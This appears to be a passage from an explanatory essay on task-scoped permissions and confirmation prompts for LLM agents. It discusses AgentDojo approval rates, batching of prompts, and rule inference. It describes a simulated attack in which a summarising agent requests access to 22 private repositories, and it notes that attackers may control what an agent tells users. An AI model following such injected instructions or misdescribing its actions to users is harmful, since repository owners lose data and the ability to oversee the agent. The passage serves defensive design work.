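A narrow permission eventually stops the agent from doing something useful, and the user gets another prompt. Shi and colleagues reply that only 6% of rule changes in their AgentDojo tests needed approval. That figure doesn't show how often a user would be interrupted, because it is a share of rule changes rather than tasks. Many AgentDojo tasks also state their goal clearly, which makes good first rules easier to write. MiniScope's solver also keeps its grants small, and its simulated users still faced regular prompts.

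Parkinson and colleagues propose combining permission prompts. In their simulated attack, an agent summarising some issues requests access to 22 private repositories, and the owner gets a single question about all of them. This makes the attack much easier to recognise than 22 separate prompts would, though nobody has tested it on people.

The wording of a confirmation prompt also matters. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that the prompt describe the action's actual effect, including the recipients and the attachment, instead of asking whether to continue. Parkinson and colleagues add that the system should compose the explanation from its own records, because an attacker may control what the agent tells the user. For Dana's email, the prompt could read "Send budget-2027.xlsx to dana@example.com?", which most users could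 answer correctly if they read it.

### Who checks the inference?

Task-scoped permissions remove one legibility problem, because users don't have to read hundreds of tool names and imagine what each might do. For a request as specific as the reply to Dana, the user only has to recognise an address and a file name.

For open-ended requests, the problem mostly moves to the inference step. Someone still has to decide whether the inferred rules match what the user meant, and rules about tool names and arguments are no easier to read than a manifest. Few users would read new rules for every request, so the model would usually decide. Some of its mistakes would be hard to notice because overly broad rules, like the unnecessary permissions that Android developers request, cause no errors.

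The inference step is at least easier to test than users' understanding. Researchers can give a model thousands of requests, compare the rules it infers with ones that experts wrote, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. The fixed manifest also limits the damage a wrong inference can do.
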